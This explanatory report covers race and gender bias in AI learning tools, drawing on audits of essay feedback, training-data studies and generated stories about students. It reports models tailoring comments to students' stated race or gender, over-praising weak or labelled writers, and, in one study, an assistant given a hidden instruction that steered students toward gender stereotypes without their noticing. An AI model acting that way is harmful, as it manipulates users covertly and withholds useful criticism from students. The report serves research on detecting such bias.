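# Race and Gender Bias from Training Data in AI Learning Tools, and Dataset Design as a Remedy

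## How training data shapes what a learning tool says

AI learning tools help students study and teachers teach. Current tools run on language models, which companies train on very large collections of text to predict the next word. People wrote that text, much of it on the web, and it reflects their assumptions about boys and girls, about Black and white families, and about who becomes an engineer. A model can repeat those assumptions when it comments on an essay or writes a story for a class. Researchers call this bias. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of bias, "systematic differences in treatment" of people or groups. This definition covers any regular difference, helpful or harmful, so showing that a particular difference hurts a student takes a further argument.

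### The tools and who uses them

An AI tutor, such as Khanmigo, explains a topic and asks questions in conversation. An essay-feedback tool comments on a draft. A grader scores finished work, and an AI teacher's assistant drafts lesson plans, worksheets or plans for handling a student's behaviour.

Students do much of their AI-assisted schoolwork outside these products, in general chatbots. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,017 American teenagers in April and May 2026 for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), and 70% said they used AI tools for schoolwork. Of those users, 68% used a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini, 41% a reading or writing assistant such as Grammarly, and 14% an AI tutor. Four in ten asked for feedback on an answer they had written themselves.

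Teachers use the tools too. In the Gallup report *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, Brenan (2026) found that 59% of K-12 educators used AI "last year". In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Ash and Senseman found that 58% of the 2,069 US public school teachers surveyed in early 2026 had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, which leaves them to judge for themselves whether an AI's comment or mark is fair.

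### From a skew in text to a skew in output

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model takes a passage from its training corpus (the collection of text it learns from) and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. To write, the model makes the same kind of prediction, draws a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. This procedure does not distinguish grammar from prejudice. *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT* (2023), a paper for physics teachers, likewise explains that a model acquires bias much as it acquires any other statistical correlation in its data.

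If "the engineer said" is followed by "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30% of the time in a corpus, a model that assigns probability p to "he" and 1 − p to "she" has an average training penalty of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This penalty is lowest at p = 0.7, so a well-trained model reproduces the proportions of the corpus.

The output also depends on how the program draws its words. Developers set a number called the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The lower the temperature, the more often the program picks the most likely words.

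| Setting | Calculation for "he" | "he" / "she" |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (faithful sampling) | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30) | 70 / 30 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) | 84 / 16 |
| Always the likeliest word | no draw takes place | 100 / 0 |

The corpus and the model are the same in every row. The last setting, called greedy decoding, can hide or exaggerate what a model has learned. The experiments in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) ran at temperature 0.7 because greedy decoding would have reduced the spread of answers to a single one.

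Lowering the temperature skews whole stories much less than it skews the engineer's pronoun. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a female protagonist in 78.6% of stories at temperature 1, in 80.5% at temperature 0.5 (with a further setting that discards the least likely words), and in 81.7% under greedy decoding. By the rule in the table, 78.6% would have risen to about 93% and then to 100%. But the rule applies to a single word choice, and a story's protagonist depends on many choices, such as a job, a name or an opening scene. Greedy decoding produces only one story per prompt, so 81.7% means that about four prompts in five led to a woman and the rest mostly to a man. These figures also show that not every skew favours men.

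Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the output of OLMo 7B with its published training corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often male or female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned female, "homemaker" most strongly at 84.8%. They then had the model continue openings about a typical day in each job and counted the gendered words in its answers. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 0.5 is one gender only, the corpus averaged 0.25 and the output 0.35, equivalent to splits of 75/25 and 85/15. Sampling settings and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, so temperature did not cause the wider gap. The counting method may explain some of the widening, since they discarded every answer that mixed male and female words but counted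 the corpus word by word.

Models pick up these patterns early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each test item pairs a stereotyped sentence, such as one about Italy's "lazy" people, with the same sentence using "diligent" instead. A higher score means the model favours the stereotype more often. In one OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining. Yahia and colleagues also measured how often the words in each sentence occur together in the model's own corpus. The model tended to favour the stereotype in the same pairs where the corpus did. This was only a correlation, absent before training and present from step 2,000 onward, and Yahia and colleagues offer their explanation for it as a conjecture.

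*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compares the gender a speech translation model assigns to individual terms with the proportions in its training corpus. When one of the models chose a masculine form in Spanish, that form was the more common one in the corpus in 221 of 243 cases. But none of the models closely followed the corpus term by term, and they seem instead to have learned its general tendency toward masculine forms. A developer who balances the pronouns used with "engineer" in the training data may therefore find that the output for "engineer" changes less than the new proportions would suggest.

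### Three ways for data to be biased

Görge and colleagues sort the biases of text data by where a researcher would have to look to measure them.

A dataset has representation bias when some group appears in it too often or too rarely. In a collection of science passages for schools, for example, nearly every scientist might be a man. No single passage would be at fault, and only a count across the whole collection would reveal the problem. Thaler and colleagues cite Wikipedia, where fewer than 18% of biographical entries are about women.

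A single sentence can express a stereotype, a fixed belief about the traits or behaviour of a social group. For example, a reading exercise that attributes a girl's low algebra mark to her being a girl expresses a stereotype, however many girls appear in the rest of the book.

Label bias is bias in the scores or tags that people attach to training examples. If teachers gave essays in African American English lower marks than essays in standard English for equally good arguments, an automated grader trained on those scores would learn the same penalty. Pretraining does not use such labels, so label bias matters most in graders and in the later stages of training.

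A developer can change the counts by adding text or swapping group words ("he" for "she"), and can delete a stereotyped sentence, but none of these steps corrects an unfair score.

### The stages at which bias enters

Developers make many choices in turning raw text into a tutoring tool. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), a paper on tutoring in schools, adapts a life-cycle diagram by Lee, Hicke, Yu, Brooks and Kizilcec (2024) that shows where bias arises in a model's initial development. The paper then discusses education, where customizing the model for schools leaves some of the earlier biases in place and may add new risks.

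Developers begin by choosing sources, and the effects are hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training text. Leaving out the forum site Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. Developers then use a word list or a classifier to remove text that looks toxic or badly written. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) note that toxicity filters may remove dialect text more often than other text. Quality filters also affect stereotypes inconsistently. In Yahia and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the top tenth of documents by one quality classifier raised the stereotype score by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

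Bias can also enter when people rate the model's answers. In post-training, the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, developers reward it for answers that raters prefer. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a reviewer who consistently ranks outputs in certain dialects lower, which could teach the model the same bias.

Studies seem to conflict on how much post-training changes a model's biases. Yahia and colleagues found that it largely preserves the biases of pretraining, while Thaler and colleagues found a large shift. After post-training on example answers, OLMo 7B came closer to an even gender split (0.21 on Thaler and colleagues' scale), and a version that also learned from preferences between answers over-represented women in most occupations. This may be because the preferred answers in that data had a more even gender balance than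 the rejected ones. The two studies used different models and tests, which may explain the difference. In Thaler and colleagues' results, women's share rose in most occupations, but jobs that people associate with men still had fewer women than other jobs. Tests built on stereotyped sentence pairs probably respond to this ordering of jobs, much of which survived post-training.

A company that builds a tutor on such a model usually begins every conversation with instructions hidden from the student, and these also affect what the tutor says. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, reviewed 70 studies of language models in education and note that telling a model to act as a "teacher" or a "student" can shift its tone, reasoning and formality. Some studies link such roles to more stereotyping. An instruction to adapt to each student's background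 would go further, encouraging the model to use whatever its training data associates with that background.

The user's prompt is the last place where bias can enter, because it supplies cues about the student's group. An explicit cue states the group ("she is a Black eighth-grader"), while an implicit cue suggests it through a name, a dialect or a hobby. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested how nine models guessed the gender of a person in a short scene. When the scene contained something that people associate with women, but the person did not engage with it, the rate of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the shift was 73% as large as when the person did engage with the concept. Student essays contain many such cues, so deleting the student's name does not remove them.

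### What a paired-prompt test can establish

To check whether a tool treats students differently, a tester can run the same task twice and change only the description of the student. Essay feedback suits this method because the essay can stay identical while the note about its writer changes from "girl" to "boy". The model samples its words at random, so its responses differ even when the prompt is the same. The tester therefore repeats each version many times and checks whether the gap between versions exceeds the variation within them. Testers usually report the size of the gap as a standardized mean difference, an effect size calculated by dividing the difference between the two average scores by the spread of the scores. They need to consider this size separately from statistical significance, because with enough runs even a trivial gap will be significant.

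What a bias test can show depends on the cue it uses to signal race. A tool that gives even-handed answers when the prompt says "a Black student" or "a white student" may still respond differently to dialect. Names suggest class, age and religion as well as race, so a tester who uses them cannot tell which of these caused a difference in the answers.

More fundamentally, the test can show that a tool's output differs, but not which stage of building the tool caused the difference. Suppose a tool praises effort in girls' essays and ideas in boys' essays. The corpus may contain more such praise, raters may have rewarded it, or a hidden instruction to be "encouraging" may have brought it out. Each would produce the same gap, so further runs only measure the gap more precisely. Frauen and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identifiability, meaning whether the data, together with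 stated assumptions, determine the effect one wants to know. In their example, an automated judge favours long answers, and collecting more of its verdicts makes a wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

Finding the stage that causes a gap requires changing one stage and holding the others fixed. A simple test is to run the same pair of prompts on the underlying model without the product's instructions. If the gap disappears, the instructions are the likely cause. Testing the corpus takes far more work. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a saved checkpoint, find the documents in the next batch of training text that seem relevant, edit them, retrain on the edited batch, and compare the result with the original model. In one case study they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention particular professions. They conclude that current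 methods of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases, and that the property they edited is not the sole cause. Their procedure also needs the full corpus and the saved checkpoints, which companies rarely publish for commercial models. Outsiders who study a commercial tutor therefore mostly have to rely on the paired-prompt test, which leaves the cause of a gap uncertain.

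### Equal treatment and suitable treatment

Even a gap with a known cause needs interpreting, because good teachers do not treat all students alike. Suppose a native speaker and a student who has been learning English for a year hand in the same paragraph with the same missing articles. A sensible teacher explains the rule to the learner and just circles the errors for the native speaker. A paired-prompt test would correctly record this as a difference in treatment. American schools put some differences in writing through an Individualized Education Program or a 504 plan, which lists the support a student with a disability receives. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of teenagers with such a plan had adjusted an AI tool to their learning needs, compared with 34% of those without one. Common Sense Media warns schools against rules that treat every student's needs as identical.

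A student's reading level bears directly on how a learning tool should word its next explanation, but race and family income do not. A tool that simplifies its explanation because a student is Black or comes from a poor family is applying a guess about a group to that student. Group averages may carry some information when nothing else is available, but in most school tasks the tool can use the student's own work. A student who gets easier material because of a wrong guess loses the chance to do harder work. Overcorrecting is also a risk, since Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs are Biased Teachers* that models can harm learning by reversing stereotypes as well as by repeating them.

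Disability and English-learner status are harder cases, because each is both a social group and a rough description of a need. "Has a disability" does not specify whether a student needs larger print, shorter sentences or more time, so a tool given only that label may offer the wrong help. Testers who include such labels need to decide beforehand what a good teacher would do with the same information, or they cannot tell a helpful difference in responses from a harmful one. Identical responses are also weak evidence of fairness by themselves. An explanation of averages that relies on baseball, for example, mainly helps students who know baseball, even if every student receives it.

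## Essay feedback that changes with the student described

School districts across the United States are piloting tools such as Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo that comment on student essays. A tool built into a school's record system may also receive a student's race, past marks or disability status. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used paired prompts to test how such information affects the comments.

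The researchers took 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders from PERSUADE, a public collection of student writing. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is a natural landform, not the work of aliens. Two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o) and two Meta models (Llama-3.1 8B and the larger Llama-3.3 70B) commented on the essays.

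The baseline prompt told the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and write inline comments that would "best address the student's needs". Tan and colleagues then added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American." They call this the marked prompt, because linguists describe a category as marked when it departs from an unstated norm. A comparative prompt instead described the student as White, male, motivated, or exceeding academic standards. The English-learner and learning-disability labels had no such counterpart, so Tan and colleagues compared them with the baseline. Twelve descriptions and a baseline, across 600 essays and four models, produced 31,200 sets of comments.

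### Finding the words that go with a label

There was too much feedback to compare by reading, so Tan and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common under one description of the student. As an invented example, suppose the comments for Black students and for White students each total 100,000 words. "Powerful" occurs 60 times in the first set and 20 times in the second, while a rarer word occurs 3 times in the first and once in the second. Both words are three times as common in the first set, but the difference for the rarer word could easily be due to chance.

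The method handles this by adding a prior, a set of imaginary occurrences that pulls the word's rate in each set toward its overall rate. Tan and colleagues built theirs from the pooled counts of the two sets. In the simplest version, the analyst adds the whole pool to each set, which means 80 occurrences of "powerful" in 200,000 words. The analyst then takes the logarithm of the word's odds in each set, subtracts one from the other, and divides the difference by the standard error, roughly the square root of 1/140 + 1/100, to get the z-score.

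| Invented counts | Black / White | With the prior | Log-odds difference | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "powerful" | 60 / 20 | 140 / 100 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| a rare word | 3 / 1 | 7 / 5 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.6 |

Tan and colleagues kept words that had a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 and occurred at least 30 times, so "powerful" would pass and the rare word would fail both tests. Chance alone gives about one word in twenty a z-score that large, so many words can pass by chance when an analyst tests a whole vocabulary. They therefore dropped words about the essay topics, kept only those that passed for more than one model, and took the 20 with the highest scores for each label. They also read the words in their original comments to agree on how each one was used.

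### What each description brought

Tan and colleagues measured the shifts by calculating the share of all words in a set of comments that came from a label's list of 20 words. They left out common words such as "the" and words about the essay topic, and controlled for the essay's score and the writer's actual background.

| Label added to the prompt | Some of its 20 words | Share at baseline | Change with the label |
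|---|---|---|---|
| Black | powerful, systemic, excellent | 1.04% | +1.87 points (+180%) |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English | 1.71% | +2.01 points (+118%) |
| Asian | respect, mindful, academic | 2.45% | +1.44 points (+59%) |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful | 6.08% | +0.58 points (+9%) |
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense | 4.91% | +3.83 points (+78%) |
| Learning disability | easier, shorter, let's | 3.26% | +3.33 points (+102%) |
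| Below academic standards | unclear, error, proofread | 10.61% | +2.37 points (+22%) |
| Unmotivated | great, love, try | 5.80% | +4.26 points (+73%) |

Comments to Black students praised personal experience ("Your personal story is powerful!") and urged them to write as "young Black leaders". Comments to Hispanic students corrected their English, much like those to English learners, and referred to culture. One comment on a community-service letter suggested adding "family responsibilities" as an example. An Asian student was told that capitalizing "I" would show "self-respect and attention to detail".

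Feedback to students described as girls was affectionate ("I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!"), and GPT-3.5 wrote to one that service could benefit "girls like us". Comments to boys and to White students dealt more with evidence and argument. A student described as below academic standards might be told "This sentence is unclear and contains a spelling error", while feedback on the same essay from a student described as a high achiever praised "a compelling argument" and suggested expanding it. Comments to students labeled as having a learning disability recommended shorter sentences and simpler wording.

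The percentages in the last column can mislead because they show relative change. The 180% increase for the Black label means that its words rose from about one in a hundred to about three in a hundred. The percentage for English learners is much smaller, but the change in words per hundred is larger. The increase for girls is about half a word per hundred.

The method also inflates the increases somewhat. Tan and colleagues chose words that were frequent under a label and then counted them in the same comments, so the share under that label was almost certain to rise. They could have avoided this by choosing the words from comments on half of the essays and counting them in comments on the other half.

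The words on the Black list are there because they were rarer under the White label, yet calling the student White still raised their share by 0.35 points over the baseline (+34%). Any mention of race seems to bring in some language about identity, which complicates the comparison between the two groups. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024) argues that bias tests become less reliable when they state a norm that ordinary text leaves unsaid, and whiteness is such a norm in American writing. Words such as "evidence", "claim" and "grammar" were rarer in feedback to students described as Black than to those described as White. Tan and colleagues published baseline shares only for the words that rose, so a reader cannot tell whether the Black label reduced comments on evidence or the White label added them.

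Tan and colleagues also replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Black names raised the share of words on the Black list, and names that were not male or not White slightly raised the share on the learning disability and low motivation lists, but these effects were smaller and noisier than those of the labels. When they compared the two essay topics, the top words overlapped by 63–72% for labels about achievement, need and motivation, but by only 24–38% for race and gender, although many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. The words a race label adds to feedback therefore depend partly on the assignment, and the study used only two.

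### Changing the gender in the essay or in the prompt

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026; first appeared November 2025) looked only at gender. The researchers chose 600 argumentative school essays that contained gendered words and ran two experiments on six models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, the related DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3 8B.

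In the first experiment, Du and colleagues used a list of 192 word pairs to change male words into female ones in 300 essays and female words into male ones in the other 300. For example, a boy who longed to join the "Seagoing Cowboys" became a girl who longed to join the "Seagoing Cowgirls". The prompt gave no information about the writer. In the second experiment, they left the essays unchanged and described the writer in the prompt as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed one.

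Du and colleagues compared the comments by their overall meaning. An embedding model converted each set of comments into 3,072 numbers, which place texts with similar meanings close together. They measured the average distance between the two versions, then shuffled the labels 5,000 times to estimate the distances that would arise if gender made no difference. As a control, they submitted 300 unaltered essays a second time and found almost no shift in the comments.

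Changing male words to female ones changed the comments of all six models, with standardized mean differences between 0.26 and 0.29. The reverse change had no reliable effect. The difference between comments to a student named John and one named Emily was 1.19 for Llama-3 8B, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 0.20 for GPT-5 mini. The other three models showed no difference.

The first experiment is hard to interpret because the pronouns in an essay usually refer to the people it discusses, not to its author. Many of the essays also respond to a set reading, and changing its hero into a woman may look like a mistake. In addition, the comments repeat the essay's own words, and one praised a student's passion for the Seagoing Cowgirls. However, repetition cannot explain everything, since it should have had an equal effect in the other direction.

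Du and colleagues examined writing samples from GPT-4o mini and Llama-3 8B. GPT-4o mini used first-person pronouns twice as often in comments to Emily as in those to John (0.16 against 0.08 per 100 words). It also used more exclamations with Emily, such as "You have a nice voice which is a real asset!" Comments to John offered options ("If you're interested in"), while those to Emily gave instructions ("Avoid overly complex sentences"). Du and colleagues conclude that the models support boys' independence and direct girls more firmly.

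Their count supports this only weakly. Wording that supports a student's independence appeared 28 times per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was unstated, so Emily received more of it than Alex. They also drew their examples from where the two sets of comments differed most, which makes the contrast look sharper than it usually is. The warmer tone toward girls is better supported, because Tan and colleagues also found it using different models and a different method.

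### When a difference is good teaching

Tan and Phalen do not want every student to receive the same comments. "Good teaching is often responsive to students' skills, needs, and experiences," they told Fox News in a statement. Many educators go further and argue for culturally responsive teaching, which acknowledges students' identities to engage them. On that view, a good teacher might write a comment that connects a Black student's essay to community leadership.

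Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, replies that a teacher decides this case by case, knowing the individual, while the models apply their patterns "wholesale" to everyone who shares a label. "Wholesale" is a little strong for an average shift of two words in a hundred, which may leave some essays untouched. But the point about knowledge holds, because a teacher who writes "young Black leaders" presumably has some idea whether the student wants to hear it, while the model had only the essay and one sentence about race.

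An English-learner label can justify explaining a grammar rule, as in the earlier example of the missing articles, but not saying less about the argument. Yet the words "claim", "evidence" and "reasoning" all appeared less often in the comments for English learners. A race label justifies neither. On the Mars assignment, which asks for evidence about a rock formation, one comment told a Hispanic student that "cultural background may shape how you view this discovery", which seems to give the student nothing to revise.

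Teachers also vary their comments a great deal, but in response to the student's work. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared a teacher with six models across three writing courses. Between drafts, the teacher significantly changed the frequency of five kinds of comment. The best model changed three, and some changed none. The comparison is loose because the models in these studies differ, but it suggests that models adjust too little to a student's progress and too much to how the student is described.

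Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, avoids the problem by describing students' skills and goals to the tool. She told Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, that she might say a student usually writes one to three sentences and should aim for four or five. The tool can then personalize its feedback without making assumptions based on the student's group.

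Headlines about the study overstate how certain it is that the labelled students lost useful criticism. Tanya Baker, director of the National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit education news outlet, that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. Tan and colleagues conclude that these students received more praise and less constructive criticism, but they infer this from vocabulary and selected comments. They did not count the substantive suggestions in each set of feedback or ask teachers to rate them.

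The feedback that models give when the student is not described is also a poor standard for good feedback. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers with comments by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose prompts did not describe the students. Mechanical fixes that required no judgement appeared in 73% of the models' comments and 48% of the teachers'. The models were less likely than the teachers to ask students to interpret their ideas or connect one part of an essay to another.

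Models can also praise too much when the student isn't labeled. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a study of feedback in higher education, found that models praised 47–57% of the lowest-scoring answers, while instructors praised 22.6%. Instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments on these answers, and models did so in 5–7%. So when a Black student receives praise instead of criticism, the model may be exaggerating a tendency it already shows with weak writers in general.

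### Two explanations for the praise

Earlier research found that teachers, especially White teachers, tend to over-praise minority students' work and hold back criticism for fear of appearing racist. A model that learned from text written by such teachers could reproduce the habit, and Tan told The Hechinger Report that models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". When Tan and colleagues compared the models with 61 teachers, the models produced even more of the teachers' most common kind of comment. This partly fits the explanation, but the comparison covered comments in general, not comments to any particular group of students.

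The other explanation is that the cause lies in the later stages of training. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) devised the word comparison that Tan and colleagues adapted, and applied it to 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "leader" and "powerful" stood out only for Black people and "independent" only for women. They suggested that efforts to reduce bias might have caused this.

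The overcorrection hypothesis is that if developers reward answers that contradict an old stereotype, the model may learn to mention power specifically when describing people the stereotype portrayed as powerless. A reader who sees "powerful" only in descriptions of Black people can infer that their power is worth remarking on, so the compliment preserves the stereotype. In Tan and colleagues' study too, "powerful" was a distinguishing word only for Black students.

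Research on hiring shows that post-training can have effects of this kind. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that a candidate's group had only a weak influence on models' hiring decisions before post-training and a stronger one afterwards, with disabled candidates receiving the largest penalty. The study attributes the uneven treatment partly to how rarely some groups appear in the training data, so post-training and the corpus may both contribute. The preference-trained OLMo model in Thaler and colleagues' study over-represented women in most occupations, which also suggests that post-training can affect bias.

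Overcorrection can explain the compliments but not the grammar lessons for Hispanic students. Training that suppressed stereotypes should have removed those lessons, and an association in the training data between "Hispanic" and "learning English" is a simpler explanation. The prompt probably also contributed, because it asked for comments that met the student's needs and then stated the student's race, which could lead a model to treat race as a need. Testing a prompt that told the model to ignore the label, or one that asked only for comments on the essay, would show how much of the shift comes from the prompt's wording.

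Companies keep their training procedures secret, so "we can only speculate on why these biases may exist," Tan and Phalen told Fox News. Researchers could go a little beyond speculation with Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta has also published the version from before post-training. They could run the same essays through both versions, though they would have to show the earlier one some sample comments first, since it does not follow instructions reliably. If "powerful" appeared for Black students only in the later version, the overcorrection hypothesis would have much more support.

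### Older models and newer ones

All four models in *Marked Pedagogies* date from 2024 or earlier. Sparks notes that the study left out ChatGPT 5.5, Meta's Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8, which were among the newest when the article appeared in June 2026. Du and colleagues tested several models from 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison with 61 teachers used newer models but did not describe the students. No published audit appears to have repeated the student-label test on a model released in 2026.

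Results from older models may not hold for newer ones. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on AI decisions about selecting students in which the size and direction of the bias differed between versions of a model. In Du and colleagues' figures, the gap between John's and Emily's comments shrank from 0.62 in GPT-4o mini to 0.20 in GPT-5 mini, but the response to swapped words inside the essay barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.26. A company that trains its models to disregard a stated gender may leave their response to subtler cues almost unchanged, and an audit that relied on labels would then record more progress than students would notice.

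### Whether bias reaches students' own writing

Neither Tan and colleagues nor Du and colleagues showed their comments to students, so nobody knows whether the essays would have improved more under one label than another. The closest evidence comes from tools that help students write.

Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, had 231 participants write German-language reviews of a business idea. Of these, 52 were university students in a classroom who received advice from an older kind of system. The rest took part online and either wrote unaided or chose from next-sentence suggestions by GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The researchers scored each word in a review by taking the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appeared near male words to how often it appeared near female words. A score of 0 means the word appeared equally often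 near both.

The groups' average scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.12, with no significant differences, and Wambsganss and colleagues drew an optimistic conclusion about AI writing support in classrooms. But the online groups had only 40 to 50 reviews each, and scores within a group typically varied by about 0.5, so a difference smaller than about 0.3 would probably have gone undetected.

The larger difficulty is that the participants had no bias to pick up. Tests of the suggestions found bias scores below 0.0001. GPT-2's internal representation of words linked careers far more closely to male names than to female names, but this link did not appear in the sentences it suggested. Wambsganss and colleagues had trained their GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 11,925 student reviews that they describe as unbiased, but GPT-3.5's suggestions were just as neutral without that training. The task is therefore a more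 likely explanation than the training data. The business idea was about ski instruction, which they acknowledge gives little opportunity for gender bias to appear.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, built a deliberately biased assistant. They asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Forty students wrote alone, 41 used Llama-3.3 70B instructed to avoid stereotypes, and 42 used the same model with a hidden instruction to steer men and women toward stereotypical jobs. Students with an assistant had to consult it at least three times but wrote the final text themselves.

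A classifier then measured each essay's share of agentic sentences, which describe someone as independent or driven to achieve. Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the recommended job matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender.

| Condition | Agentic share, men | Agentic share, women | Gap | Jobs matching the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45.0% |
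| Neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39.0% |
| Biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71.4% |

The biased assistant doubled the gap between men's and women's scores by lowering the women's, while the men's barely changed. None of the 42 students who used it reported noticing anything unusual, and they rated its influence on their writing slightly lower than the neutral group rated their assistant's influence.

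This is good evidence that an assistant's bias can pass into students' work unnoticed, and it could plausibly explain the earlier null result. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in schools, because the bias came from an instruction that no honest company would write. Also, 72% of the participants were men, and everyone who had an assistant used the same model in a single session. A tool that comments on a finished draft may also have less influence than one that helps to write it, because it supplies fewer ready-made sentences.

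Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant may even reduce stereotyping, since the neutral group had the smallest gap, though the difference between that group and the unaided one was not significant. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) tested a stronger intervention, in which people wrote stories with predictive text configured to contradict gender stereotypes. According to Hossain and colleagues, the writers' stereotypes persisted. The gap among students who wrote without AI shows that students bring their own assumptions to their writing, and a fairer tool does not by itself remove them.

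## Generated stories about star and struggling students

In the feedback studies, researchers told a model who the student was or left clues in the essay. Teachers also use models to write reading passages and word problems about invented students, and the model then has to choose the names. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) tested which students models invent when nobody specifies race or gender.

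Between August and November 2023, researchers collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Llama 2, PaLM 2 and Claude 2.0. They wrote 100 prompts about school, work and personal relationships and ran each one 1,000 times on every model. For each of 15 school subjects, one prompt asked for a story about an American student who "excels in science class", for example, and another asked for one about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". Each type of prompt produced 75,000 stories. The companies have since replaced all five models, so the results describe the chatbots of 2023. The journal version, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, covers the same five models.

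### From a first name to a likely race

Nine in ten responses gave characters only a first name, so Shieh and colleagues had to infer race from that. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to extract each character's name and the gendered words used for the character, such as "she" or "Mr". About 98% of what it extracted was correct on 4,600 stories they had labelled by hand.

The researchers inferred each character's gender from the gendered words in the story. For race, they used Florida's voter records, in which 27 million people state their own race, to calculate the racial breakdown of people with each first name. Of the voters called Maria, 72.3% are Hispanic or Latino, so each Maria in a story adds 0.723 to the Latino count and a total of 0.277 to other groups. Florida's records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so for these groups the researchers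 used the countries of people listed on Wikipedia.

### Omission and subordination

Shieh and colleagues measured omission on the prompts without a junior character. They calculated a representation ratio by dividing each group's share of the characters by its share of the US population. White characters made up 71.0% of the characters in ChatGPT 3.5's school stories, the lowest White share for any model in any setting. White people were 59.3% of the population, so the ratio was about 1.2. For the other racial groups, the median ratios were between 0.22 and 0.66.

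The subordination ratio, calculated from the mentoring stories, is a group's share of the struggling students divided by its share of the stars. A ratio above 1 means that the models cast the group as struggling more often than as stars. The ratio can also be calculated for a single name. The models named the struggling student Maria in 13,580 of the 75,000 mentoring stories (18.1%) and the star Maria in 364 (0.49%), a ratio of about 37.

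| Name | Likeliest group | Lone successful student | Star | Struggling | Struggling / star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | Latina | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | Latino | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern | 0 | 0 | 134 | no stars |
| Priya | Asian | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
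| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

Amari and Priya break the pattern, but only because of PaLM 2, which wrote every story in which either was the star.

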